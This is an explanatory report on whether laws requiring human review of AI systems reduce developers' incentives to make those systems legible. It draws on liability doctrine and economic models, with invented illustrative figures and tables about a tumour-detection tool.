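# Do human oversight mandates weaken developers' incentives to build legible AI?

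## The claim and the terms it uses

Many laws and professional rules require a person to supervise an AI system, check its recommendations, or be able to overrule it. These rules are called *oversight mandates*. Legislators adopt them to protect people from the system's errors. Some legal scholars and safety researchers suspect that once a human reviewer is held responsible for those errors, the company that built the system may have less reason to make it understandable.

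In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI tool to look for tumours in chest scans. A professional rule requires a doctor to make the final decision. The tool rates one patient's scan as clear. The radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and signs the report. Eight months later the patient learns of a tumour that was visible all along, and sues.

The company that built and sold the tool is the *developer*, the hospital that bought and uses it is the *deployer*, and the radiologist is the *reviewer*. In England the patient would most likely bring a claim against the radiologist and the hospital, as Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They compare the doctor to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Under NHS England guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision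 and may be legally accountable for it. A claim against the doctor is also easier to prove, because a claim against the developer would require the patient to find and demonstrate a defect inside opaque software. If the doctor is found negligent, the hospital pays through vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's negligence.

### Legibility

A more legible tool might have helped the radiologist catch the error. *Legibility* is how well a competent user can tell what an AI output is based on and when it is likely to be wrong. It covers interpretability, calibration and explanation, and a developer can invest in each separately.

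*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can follow how a system gets from its inputs to its output. A risk score that adds two points for smoking and three for a large nodule is highly interpretable because the doctor can redo the sum, while a neural network that combines millions of pixel values is not.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a tool gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of containing a tumour, about 80 of them should contain one. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of any single one. A radiologist therefore can't check it from one scan. Someone has to collect outcomes over many cases, and the developer is often best placed to do that.

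*Explanation* means the reasons or evidence a system shows its user for a particular output. A saliency map, for instance, colours the regions of a scan that most influenced the output.

A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. An opaque network may be well calibrated, and a persuasive explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. But oversight seems difficult without some legibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists explainability and communicated uncertainty among oversight's possible prerequisites. A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones must either redo the work or trust the machine. Accepting an output with less checking than the system's error rate warrants is *over-reliance*, which psychologists call automation bias.

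### How liability is supposed to produce care

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under the Learned Hand formula, one test of reasonable care, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. *Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so the defendant pays even for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

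Economists see strict liability and negligence as ways to get whoever bears the liability to take care. Under strict liability, a firm treats damages as a cost, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents. Under negligence, it takes the same precautions because skipping them would put it at fault. Neither rule has much effect on a party that is unlikely to have to pay damages.

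Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer of the scan tool could add a well-calibrated confidence display for $2 million, and that the display would prevent ten missed tumours at $500,000 in damages each. A developer that pays all the damages would spend $2 million to save $5 million. If hospitals and doctors pay four-fifths of the damages, the developer saves only $1 million and so loses $1 million on the display, even though the display prevents more harm than it costs.

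Htin turns this into a legal argument in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin argues that a developer is negligent when it ships a "black box" and leaves its customers to bear the cost of safety, because building in interpretability during training costs much less than oversight by every downstream user. Htin gives no figures for either cost, and the comparison surely varies with the system.

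### Reviewer duties and design duties

An oversight mandate can impose two different obligations. A *reviewer duty* requires the deployer or the reviewer to check outputs. A *design duty* requires the developer to build a system that people can understand and override. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out, the EU's AI Act contains both, with one article governing the design of high-risk systems and another requiring deployers to assign competent, trained staff to oversee them.

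The claim mainly concerns reviewer duties. A rule that only requires a doctor to decide, for example, places no obligation on the developer. A design duty, by contrast, gives the developer a direct incentive to build legible AI, at least where it is enforced.

### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. The mandate places responsibility for errors on the reviewer, or on the deployer that employs the reviewer.
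2. The developer's own exposure to liability falls.
3. Buyers do not make up the lost incentive by paying for legibility.
4. The developer therefore builds less of it.

No published study appears to measure the whole causal chain by comparing what developers spent on legibility before and after a mandate took effect. Anyone assessing the claim has to rely on evidence about the separate steps.

In medicine, responsibility plausibly falls on the reviewer. Surgeons in qualitative studies generally accept that they remain the "captain of the ship", according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES. But doctors were responsible for their diagnoses long before AI, so a mandate that restates this may change little. A mandate should matter most where the realistic alternative is a system that acts alone, with no reviewer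 for the patient to sue.

Legal doctrine and contracts determine whether the developer's exposure to liability falls, and how far. Courts can still hold a developer liable for a defective design, poor testing or a missing warning, as the SAGES paper notes. Under the US learned-intermediary rule, however, a drug or device maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that human reviewers can serve as "liability shields". Defendants in product cases have long blamed user error, and a mandatory reviewer gives them more occasions to do so. A doctor who loses in an English court can seek a contribution from the developer. Lawton and colleagues expect this to fail often, because the doctor must first establish that the developer is liable, and a contract may have excluded the claim.

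Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and concluded that the opacity of such systems makes it hard to hold their developers liable under traditional rules. If so, a developer may escape liability because nobody can prove what went wrong. That would give developers a reason to build opaque systems with or without an oversight mandate.

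The claim looks most vulnerable to the buyers' response. In the invented example, hospitals and doctors would save $4 million from the display, so they could offer the developer the missing $1 million and still be better off. This channel is known as price pass-through. The claim holds only if something prevents that offer.

Taken further, this reasoning leads to a rival prediction that reviewers who face liability will demand tools they can check, so the mandate will *raise* spending on legibility. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes a similar argument that doctors can point to their professional duties and insist on explicable systems. It also reports the reply that accuracy alone is enough for responsible use, in which case a liable doctor might ask for lower error rates rather than explanations.

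There is a little evidence on what doctors want. To inform the design of explainable systems, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians about the errors they anticipate from medical AI and how those errors connect to their legal concerns. Interviews like these can show that legal exposure shapes what a doctor hopes to see from a tool, but not what a hospital's purchasing department, which usually signs the contract, will pay for. Doctors can also protect themselves in other ways. Mansi and Riedl note that physicians who fear lawsuits order extra tests and refer more patients to specialists, and Lawton and colleagues expect that many will just turn the machine off. Extra tests and referrals give a developer no incentive to make its tool more legible. Switching the tool off might eventually create one, if lost sales led the developer to learn that doctors wanted something they could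 check.

The last link has a technical limit, since a developer with every incentive to build a legible system may not know how. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing out its logic, and Htin observes that often even they cannot work out the mechanism of a failure. Some tools are valuable because they detect patterns in a scan that no human can see. A radiologist cannot verify such a finding by examining the scan more closely, and a well-calibrated confidence figure may be the best the developer can offer. Recent frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. A fall in legibility over time is therefore poor evidence for the claim. Comparing developers who work with similar technology under different liability rules would provide much better evidence.

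### Where the claim comes from

The worry about operators is older than the current generation of AI. Elish (2019) named it in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

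One of Elish's cases, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, was in large part a failure of legibility. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. News coverage blamed human error. The presidential commission also stressed the operators' failures, yet one of its central recommendations was to pay more attention to how people and control systems interact. So designers can face pressure to improve a system even when its operators are blamed. Here, though, the pressure came from a public inquiry, while the claim about AI developers is about liability.

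The claim about mandates usually starts from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and sorted them by the role they give the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise the human's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

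Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In studies that Green cites, explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones.

The second finding is that, if the oversight does not work, requiring it makes flawed algorithms look safe and lets vendors and agencies "shirk accountability", as Green puts it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, also blamed the investigation.

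This is good evidence that vendors will blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence about what they build. Green's survey coded the text of policies and did not track vendors' products, and the Detroit companies were responding to bad publicity rather than paying damages. Green's material on explanations even weakens the claim, because if explanations don't help reviewers, a hospital may be sensible not to pay for them.

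Later writers have extended the argument to private developers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to the EU's draft AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to describe a product as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are suspicious of legibility itself. They list interpretability among the techniques that shift the perception and control of risk onto operators and users, and they warn that many current approaches to AI safety launder responsibility in this way. On that view, a developer might add a confidence display partly so that it can later say the doctor had been told how reliable the output was.

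Darapaneni and colleagues give the most direct recent statement of the incentive problem, drawing on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. They argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability has an incentive to under-invest in prevention. They apply this to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as give advice. In their account, the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step faces liability, while the designer of the retrieval or memory component that caused the error does not. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on what developers in that position spend on prevention.

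## Models of whether the reviewer's liability reaches the developer

Darapaneni and colleagues expect a party that faces no liability to spend too little on prevention. Price pass-through could prevent this, because errors can cost a developer money through a lower price for its product even if no patient sues it. Economists have modelled this channel for ordinary products and, more recently, for AI. In the simplest models, it fully preserves the developer's incentives even when the reviewer bears all the liability.

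### When the price carries the whole liability

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed products whose users injure other people in *Manufacturer liability for harms caused by consumers to others* (2005). If the law makes users pay for all of the harm, the manufacturer still chooses the efficient level of safety, as long as users can afford the damages and can see how safe the product is. Users will pay more for a product that exposes them to lower damages, so a manufacturer that skimps on safety has to charge less.

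Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, get the same result for AI that gives advice. In their model, the developer is a monopolist that chooses the tool's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy the tool and then how much effort to put into the decision. A wrong decision harms someone else, and the law divides the damages between the user and the developer.

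A user will pay at most what they expect the tool to save them. If better accuracy cuts the user's expected damages by $1, the user will pay $1 more, and a developer with a monopoly can charge the full dollar. The developer therefore keeps improving the tool until another dollar spent on accuracy would prevent less than a dollar of harm. When users judge the tool's accuracy correctly, the best rule puts all the liability on them, because shifting part of it to the developer would lead users to put too little effort into their decisions.

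An invented example shows how this could work for legibility. A developer sells a scan-reading tool to one hospital group, which uses it on 10,000 cases a year. The tool gets 100 of them wrong, and each error the radiologists miss costs $50,000 in damages. They miss 60 errors if the tool is opaque and 30 if it is legible, so legibility reduces annual damages by $1.5 million, from $3 million to $1.5 million. Providing it costs the developer $1 million a year.

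| Who pays the damages | What the deployer believes | Extra price it will pay for legibility | Developer's own saving in damages | Does the developer build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Knows the true figures | $1.5m | $0 | Yes |
| Developer | Makes no difference | $0 | $1.5m | Yes |
| Half each | Knows the true figures | $0.75m | $0.75m | Yes |
| Half each | Cannot verify any benefit | $0 | $0.75m | No |
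| Deployer | Cannot verify any benefit | $0 | $0 | No |
| Deployer | Thinks the opaque version misses only 35 errors | $0.25m | $0 | No |

More generally, if the deployer bears a share *a* of the damages and expects a fraction *v* of the true saving, the developer gains (1 − *a*) + *av* of the $1.5 million. An oversight mandate raises *a*. This makes no difference if the deployer recognises the full saving (*v* = 1), because the developer recovers through a higher price whatever it no longer saves in damages. But if the deployer can verify none of the saving (*v* = 0), the developer stops building legibility once the deployer bears more than a third of the damages. The mandate therefore weakens the developer's incentive only if it shifts liability to the deployer and the deployer undervalues what legibility would save it.

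The table assumes that the developer can charge as much as the deployer is willing to pay, and that radiologists check equally carefully no matter who pays the damages. The second assumption is doubtful, and dropping it changes the results considerably.

### Liability too small to reach the developer

Hay and Spier's result depends on the user being able to pay the damages it owes. Suppose the hospital group in the example has only $1 million available for damages. It owes $3 million with the opaque tool and $1.5 million with the legible one, but in either case it pays $1 million and goes bankrupt. Legibility saves the group nothing, so it won't pay extra for a legible tool, however well it understands the tool.

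Hay and Spier propose making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. The developer would then owe $2 million with the opaque tool and $500,000 with the legible one, which restores its full $1.5 million incentive. Insurance could also help, but only if the insurer charges less to hospitals that use the legible version. Otherwise the hospital passes its losses to the insurer and has no more reason than before to care which tool it buys.

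Even a user who can pay may face too little liability to change what the developer builds. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, study a 2024 US federal rule that bars healthcare providers who receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. When the health department proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but might be liable for decisions they made relying on them. A reviewer under an oversight mandate is in a similar position.

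In the model, an AI firm chooses how accurate its tool will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. Accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more, for example because there is less data. A physician then decides in each case whether to consult the tool. If the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, and the physician follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, the physician pays a penalty.

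When the penalty is small, the physician consults the tool less often for disadvantaged patients. As the penalty grows, the firm shifts investment towards accuracy for that group, and past some threshold it switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. The physician's use of the tool then recovers. Liability for the physician can therefore change the firm's design, but low liability mostly means that some disadvantaged patients go without the tool. Lawton and colleagues expect this defensive behaviour from doctors who switch the machine off.

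Luan and colleagues assume that the physician knows how accurate the tool is for each group, and they leave out malpractice liability, the kind most relevant to a missed tumour. They also find that a design duty requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off, because the firm may comply by cutting accuracy sharply for one group while raising it only modestly for the other.

Safety standards can backfire in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. Weak safety rules that bind only the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both companies can make it safer than no regulation or regulation of one company alone. The model covers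 minimum standards and does not directly address damages or legibility, but it gives a reason to doubt that rules for the downstream party will reliably influence the upstream one.

### Deployers who trust the tool too much

Obidzinski and Oytana focus mainly on users who overestimate the tool's accuracy, which is a cause of over-reliance. In their model, whether these users also pay too little for improvements depends on how their error changes as the tool gets better.

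Suppose the hospital group underestimates the missed errors from each version of the tool by 25, so it believes that the opaque one leads to 35 and the legible one to 5. It still sees a difference of 30 errors and will pay $1.5 million for legibility. In the last row of the table, the hospital group is wrong only about the opaque version. It thinks that legibility will prevent 5 missed errors instead of 30, so it offers a sixth of what legibility is worth.

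Obidzinski and Oytana show that a developer whose customers bear all the liability invests too little in accuracy if the accuracy customers perceive rises more slowly than true accuracy. If it rises faster, the developer invests too much, because customers overpay for each improvement. Both cases are possible in the model, but only the first supports the claim that oversight mandates weaken developers' incentives.

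The bias also reduces the user's effort. In the model, the benefit of effort is proportional to the chance that the tool is wrong. A doctor who believes that a tool errs 5% of the time, when it really errs 10% of the time, therefore sees only half the true benefit. This effort tells the doctor whether a treatment would help the patient if the AI's diagnosis were right, but it doesn't reveal whether the diagnosis is wrong. It still prevents some harm from wrong diagnoses, because the doctor sometimes finds that the treatment wouldn't help even if the diagnosis were right.

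Moving some liability to the developer can help when users are biased, but it doesn't always. It gives the developer a direct reason to improve accuracy. But users make less effort when the tool is more accurate, and a developer that shares the liability has to pay for some of the resulting mistakes. This can lead the developer to choose lower accuracy than before.

A developer could try to correct its customers' beliefs, partly through a well-calibrated confidence display that shows users how often the tool is unsure. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist has no reason to educate its customers in this way. In the example, the hospital group expects the opaque tool to cost it $1.75 million in damages, when the true figure is $3 million. If the developer tells it the truth, the hospital group will pay $1.25 million less for the opaque tool and $1.5 million more than that reduced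 price for the legible one. Selling the legible tool therefore brings in only $250,000 more than selling the opaque tool to an uninformed hospital group. The developer would gain the same revenue from the legible tool if it kept quiet, and in both cases it spends $1 million on legibility.

Competition might change this. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a developer with rivals could gain from correcting customers' beliefs about the rivals' products. For example, a company with a legible tool would have a strong reason to publicise how many errors doctors miss when they use a rival's opaque one. They leave this possibility for future research.

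It is still unclear how common the bias is. Among the studies Obidzinski and Oytana cite, one found that managers rely too heavily on AI advice, another found that radiologists make too little use of AI predictions, and a third found no significant bias in either direction among child-protection workers. Obidzinski and Oytana also note that explainable AI has had little success in correcting overestimation, which agrees with the studies Green cites.

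### Quality the deployer cannot see

Even an unbiased deployer may be unable to tell a good tool from a bad one. Suppose the hospital group tests each version on 500 scans. Each test should include about five AI errors. On average, the radiologists would miss three of them with the opaque version and one or two with the legible version, a difference that chance could easily hide. The hospital group would also have to know which scans the tool got wrong, and that might take months for some scans.

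De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, show how hidden quality affects the developer's incentives. Their model has two players, an AI developer and an expert such as a doctor, lawyer or architect. The expert buys, uses and checks the tool, and so is both deployer and reviewer.

The expert chooses between a safe option, which has a payoff of zero and harms nobody, and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option gives the expert a payoff of V, but with probability *q* the circumstances are bad and it harms a third party by H, which is larger than V. In that case the expert also loses *d*, which represents reputational damage and concern about the victim.

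Before choosing, the expert can ask the AI. With probability ρ the AI is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, which here means basing its answer on false information, and its recommendation is correct half the time. An AI with ρ = 0.5 is therefore right 75% of the time. Everyone knows the baseline value of ρ that existing technology provides. The developer can pay to raise it, but nobody else can see whether the developer has done so.

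The game runs as follows:

1. The developer secretly chooses how much to invest in accuracy, and it sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price, forms an expectation about accuracy and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI gives its recommendation.
4. The expert can pay a cost *k* to check it. If the AI has hallucinated, the check reveals this with probability *m*. It never raises a false alarm.
5. The expert chooses the safe or the risky option, and someone pays for any harm.

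Suppose first that the expert pays, which De Chiara and colleagues call operator liability. The expert then bears all of the costs, and so has exactly the right incentives to check the tool and to choose between the options. But the developer invests nothing, so accuracy stays at its baseline.

The price the expert will pay depends on how accurate they believe the tool to be. Secret investment in accuracy cannot change that belief, so it costs the developer money and earns it nothing. The expert works this out and pays only for baseline accuracy, even if the developer would build a better tool for a higher price. The developer cannot signal quality by charging more, because that usually works only where the better product costs more to make per unit, and in this model it doesn't.

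This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim about mandates, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the expert cannot observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues also show that, as in Hay and Spier, operator liability would lead the developer to invest efficiently if the expert could observe accuracy. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers usually keep their training data and architecture confidential, so buyers know only roughly how good a standard model is. Published test results reveal some aspects of quality, so the assumption will fit some products better than others.

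Now suppose that the developer pays for harm that results when the expert follows the AI's recommendation. If the expert doesn't check, harm occurs when the circumstances are bad, the AI hallucinates and the coin flip lands on the risky option. The probability of this is *q*(1 − ρ)/2. Raising ρ therefore reduces the developer's expected liability by *q*H/2 per unit of ρ, and the developer invests until the marginal cost of accuracy equals that amount.

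If the expert does check, only a fraction 1 − *m* of the hallucinations get through, so the developer invests until the marginal cost equals (1 − *m*)*q*H/2. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with a chart that uses *q* = 0.3, H = 20 and *m* = 0.8. With those values, checking lowers the marginal return on accuracy from 3 to 0.6.

A mandate could therefore reduce investment in accuracy even if the developer stays fully liable. If the law gets experts to check when they otherwise would not, the developer's incentive falls by the share of errors that the experts catch. Part of that fall is efficient, because preventing an error is worth less when someone will catch it anyway.

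De Chiara and colleagues find conditions under which an expert who gets better at checking ends up with a worse tool. The developer can invest heavily, so that the expert sees no need to check, or invest less and count on the expert to catch most of the errors. As the expert's checking ability, *m*, rises, the second plan becomes cheaper for the developer. At some point the developer switches to it, even if heavy investment would have been better for the two of them together, because the developer ignores the burden of checking on the expert. This can happen only if the expert cares enough about reputation to check even when somebody else pays the damages.

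When damages are shared, both investment conditions shrink in proportion to the developer's share. This happened in the fourth row of the table, where the developer paid half the damages and the hospital group could not verify the benefit.

A developer that cannot prove the quality of its tool could offer to pay for the harm instead. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a company to investing in avoiding infringement, because customers know the company will bear the cost if it doesn't. The hospital group could likewise trust a developer that promised to cover claims over missed tumours.

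### Careless reviewers

Making the developer pay, whether by law or by contract, gives the reviewer less reason to check. In the model, an expert with little reputation at stake stops checking and always takes the risky option when the AI recommends it.

The formulas and chart values in De Chiara and colleagues' paper show that developer liability can improve a tool and still increase harm. Take a tool with a baseline ρ of 0.5, which is right 75% of the time. Under operator liability, the developer doesn't improve it, but the expert checks it and catches 80% of the hallucinations. Harm occurs in 1.5% of cases. Under developer liability, the developer improves the tool until it is right about 82% of the time, but the expert no longer checks it. Harm then occurs in 5.5% of cases, more than three times as often.

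With those values, operator liability gives the larger total benefit for tools that are right between about 57% and 83% of the time. For less accurate tools, neither rule leads anyone to use the AI. For more accurate ones, developer liability is better, since checking adds less and the extra investment matters more. The exact percentages mean little, because the values were chosen to illustrate the theory, not estimated from data. But whatever the values, operator liability can be better in the model only if it leads the expert to check, and developer liability is always better once the baseline technology is good enough.

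Experts who care more about their reputation may still check the tool when the developer is liable. They may also refuse to use a mediocre tool, because they know they would be tempted not to check it and that a bad outcome would hurt them. Doctors surely have more at stake than the damages, as Mansi and Riedl's interviews about legal fears suggest, so the careless expert in the example is an extreme case.

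### Making the developer liable only if the reviewer checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule they call conditional developer liability, which is meant to motivate both the expert and the developer. The expert is liable by default, but the developer pays if the expert checked the AI's recommendation and harm occurred anyway.

Under the rule, checking protects experts from damages as well as from mistakes, so they check in more situations than is efficient. The developer is liable for whatever the check doesn't catch, which gives it a reason to invest in the tool. When the tool is moderately accurate, the rule can produce both careful reviewers and a better tool. When the tool is already very accurate, however, experts don't check even under this rule, so the developer escapes liability and invests nothing. In that case, ordinary developer liability works better.

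The rule also requires that the expert be able to prove in court that a check took place. If the expert has little reputation at stake, the court must also know what the check found. Otherwise, in the model, the expert checks the recommendation, discovers that it is a hallucination and follows it anyway, knowing that the developer will pay. For low-risk decisions, some experts check only to shift the liability, and this is more likely when checks are bad at catching errors. A tool that is hard to check would therefore tend to encourage such checks.

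A reviewer duty that courts enforce through negligence partly resembles this rule, since a doctor who checked properly is not at fault. But under ordinary negligence law, the developer doesn't then automatically owe the damages, and the patient still has to establish a claim against it. If that claim fails, neither the doctor nor the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues find that having nobody liable combines the worst of both rules, because experts are careless and developers don't invest.

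Another option is to hold the developer liable if the tool falls below a minimum accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana doubt that courts could apply such a standard well. A court would have to know what level of accuracy was worth the investment and how much the developer had actually invested. Both are especially hard to judge for a system whose workings even its creators can't follow.

In practice, much of the evidence about whether a reviewer checked the tool's output would come from the tool's own logs, which the developer designs. Chan (2026) examines this problem in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* for AI that acts as a doctor, where developers can shape the record that their future liability depends on.

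### From accuracy to legibility

All these models of liability concern accuracy or safety. None of them lets the developer choose how legible to make its tool, though other economists have modelled explanation and autonomy as choices. The results about accuracy do not automatically apply to legibility, because greater legibility, unlike greater accuracy, prevents harm only if somebody checks the tool.

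In De Chiara and colleagues' model, legibility would most naturally affect *k*, the cost of checking, and *m*, the chance that a check reveals a hallucination. A diagnosis that comes with links to the studies behind it takes less effort to check. A well-calibrated confidence figure could help the expert catch more errors by showing where to look. The model treats both quantities as fixed, but it shows that an expert will pay more for a tool that is easier to check, whoever is liable.

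The claim about mandates depends partly on whether buyers can see how easy a tool is to check. If they can, a developer can profit from making the tool easier to check, even when the expert bears all the liability and buyers cannot see the tool's accuracy. If they cannot, the argument about hidden accuracy presumably applies to legibility too, and the developer will not invest in it.

Buyers can probably observe only part of a tool's legibility. A hospital can see in a sales demonstration that a tool gives reasons or displays a confidence score, but not whether the reasons reflect how the system reached its answer or whether the score is well calibrated. So developers whose customers bear the liability would probably spend on explanations that look good in a demonstration and neglect calibration. The models don't prove this prediction, but someone could test it by comparing products.

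Making the developer liable doesn't guarantee legibility either. When the expert checks, the probability of harm in the model is *q*(1 − ρ)(1 − *m*)/2, so raising *m* slightly saves a liable developer *q*(1 − ρ)H/2 per unit of *m*. If the expert never checks, raising *m* saves nothing. The second row of the table, in which the developer pays all the damages and builds legibility, therefore depends on radiologists continuing to look carefully. If they sign whatever the tool suggests, they miss all 100 errors and the damages are $5 million with either version, so legibility saves the developer nothing. Improving accuracy still saves the developer $50,000 for each error the tool no longer makes. A fully liable developer with careless customers would therefore tend to build an accurate but opaque tool.

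So a mandate that actually makes people check could raise a liable developer's spending on legibility while lowering its spending on accuracy. But the same mandate could move liability to the reviewer, which would tend to lower spending on legibility if buyers can't tell what they are getting. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. The formula also implies that legibility loses value to the developer as tools improve, because there are fewer errors for a reviewer to catch.

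These are inferences from a formula that De Chiara and colleagues derived for another purpose. A proper model would let the developer choose accuracy and legibility together and would work out how the expert responds. Its results could differ from what each formula suggests separately. For instance, a more legible tool might persuade an expert to check who otherwise would not, and the added legibility would then be worth much more to a liable developer than a small change in *m* implies. Under conditional liability the incentive could reverse, because a developer that pays damages only if the expert checked might prefer a tool that is too laborious to check, at least if buyers discovered this only after buying it.

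The best evidence on how strongly real companies respond to liability comes from medical devices and small aircraft. Hospitals also differ from the models in who decides what to buy. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the expert pays for the tool, checks its output and bears the liability, so the person who would benefit from legibility also decides whether to buy it. In a hospital, the purchasing department decides, and it may have no financial reason to care how many errors the doctors miss if they and their insurers pay the damages.

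## Models in which the design changes who is liable

In the models so far, the law divides the damages before the developer designs anything, but a court might take the design into account. A radiologist who accepts a tool's answer when the reason given for it is visibly wrong has a poor excuse, while one who was given no reason can more plausibly blame the tool. A developer could then reduce its liability by making its tool explain more, and an oversight mandate would guarantee that someone is there to receive the explanation. This is probably the best theoretical reply to the claim that such mandates weaken the incentive to build legible AI.

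### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) make the argument for medicine in *Explainability matters* by comparing two extreme tools. The "Oracle" gives a diagnosis without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" justifies its diagnosis as precisely as another doctor would. In both cases a doctor makes the final decision, and a wrong decision leads to damages of *L*.

If a doctor agrees with the Oracle and it is right, nobody sues. If it is wrong, the doctor has two defences. The machine reached the same conclusion, which suggests that the doctor was not careless, and the machine may have been defective, in which case its manufacturer should pay. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that the doctor pays between nothing and the full damages, *L*, and write the doctor's payoff as *X*, a number between −*L* and 0. A doctor who disagrees with the Oracle pays nothing if it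 was wrong and the full *L* if it was right.

If the Oracle is right with probability *p*, agreeing has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*X* and disagreeing has one of −*pL*. The two are equal when

*p*′ = *X* / (*X* − *L*)

Above that accuracy, the doctor does better by agreeing. If the doctor and the manufacturer split the damages equally, *p*′ is one third. Even if the doctor pays all the damages, *p*′ is only one half. So a doctor who cares only about liability will agree with any Oracle that is right more than half the time. Wei and colleagues regard this as defensive medicine, since it protects the doctor without helping the patient.

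With the Colleague, the doctor pays the full *L* for every wrong decision. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis could have checked the reasoning, and a doctor who rejects a right one should have found the reasoning persuasive. The doctor can agree every time, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, or assess each diagnosis independently. The success of the assessment depends on the tool's explainability, *E*, and the doctor's diligence, *k* (a different quantity from the cost of checking that De Chiara and colleagues call *k*). Both run from 0 to 1. The doctor catches a wrong diagnosis with probability *kpE* and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Assessing therefore has an expected cost of

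(1 − *kpE*)(1 − *p*)*L* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*)*pL*

This is lower than the cost of always agreeing if the doctor's diligence exceeds

*k*′ = (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

For a tool that is right 70% of the time, *k*′ is 0.50 if the tool is fully explainable and about 0.81 if *E* is 0.5. So better explanations make checking worthwhile for less diligent doctors. The manufacturer's liability shrinks to a few cases, mainly those where the explanation misrepresents how the system reached its answer and so misleads a careful doctor.

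Wei and colleagues conclude that once a tool is accurate enough for certification, its manufacturer should care more about explainability than about further accuracy, because only explainability transfers responsibility to the doctor. They argue this verbally and do not derive it from their model, in which the manufacturer makes no decisions, including about price, and explanations cost it nothing.

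### Who would want the Colleague

The same formulas suggest that many doctors would prefer the Oracle. The figures in the rest of this discussion are this report's calculations from those formulas, and Wei and colleagues do not report them.

Suppose both tools are right 70% of the time, the Colleague is fully explainable, and the doctor and the developer split the damages equally if the doctor follows a wrong Oracle. Always agreeing with the Oracle then costs the doctor 0.15*L* per case on average. A doctor with a diligence of 0.6 does better by assessing the Colleague's reasoning than by accepting it blindly, but still pays 0.258*L* on average. Only doctors with a diligence above about 0.86 would prefer the Colleague. If the doctor's share of the damages under the Oracle were below 30%, even a perfectly diligent doctor would prefer the Oracle.

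Patients, however, do better with the Colleague, because wrong decisions fall from 30% of cases to 25.8%. The doctor pays more only because the developer no longer contributes.

| Tool and liability | Wrong decisions | Doctor pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, damages split equally | 30% | 0.15*L* | 0.15*L* |
| Useful explanation, doctor liable | 25.8% | 0.258*L* | 0 |
| Explanation that doesn't help, doctor liable | 30% | 0.30*L* | 0 |
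| Opaque, doctor liable for every error | 30% | 0.30*L* | 0 |

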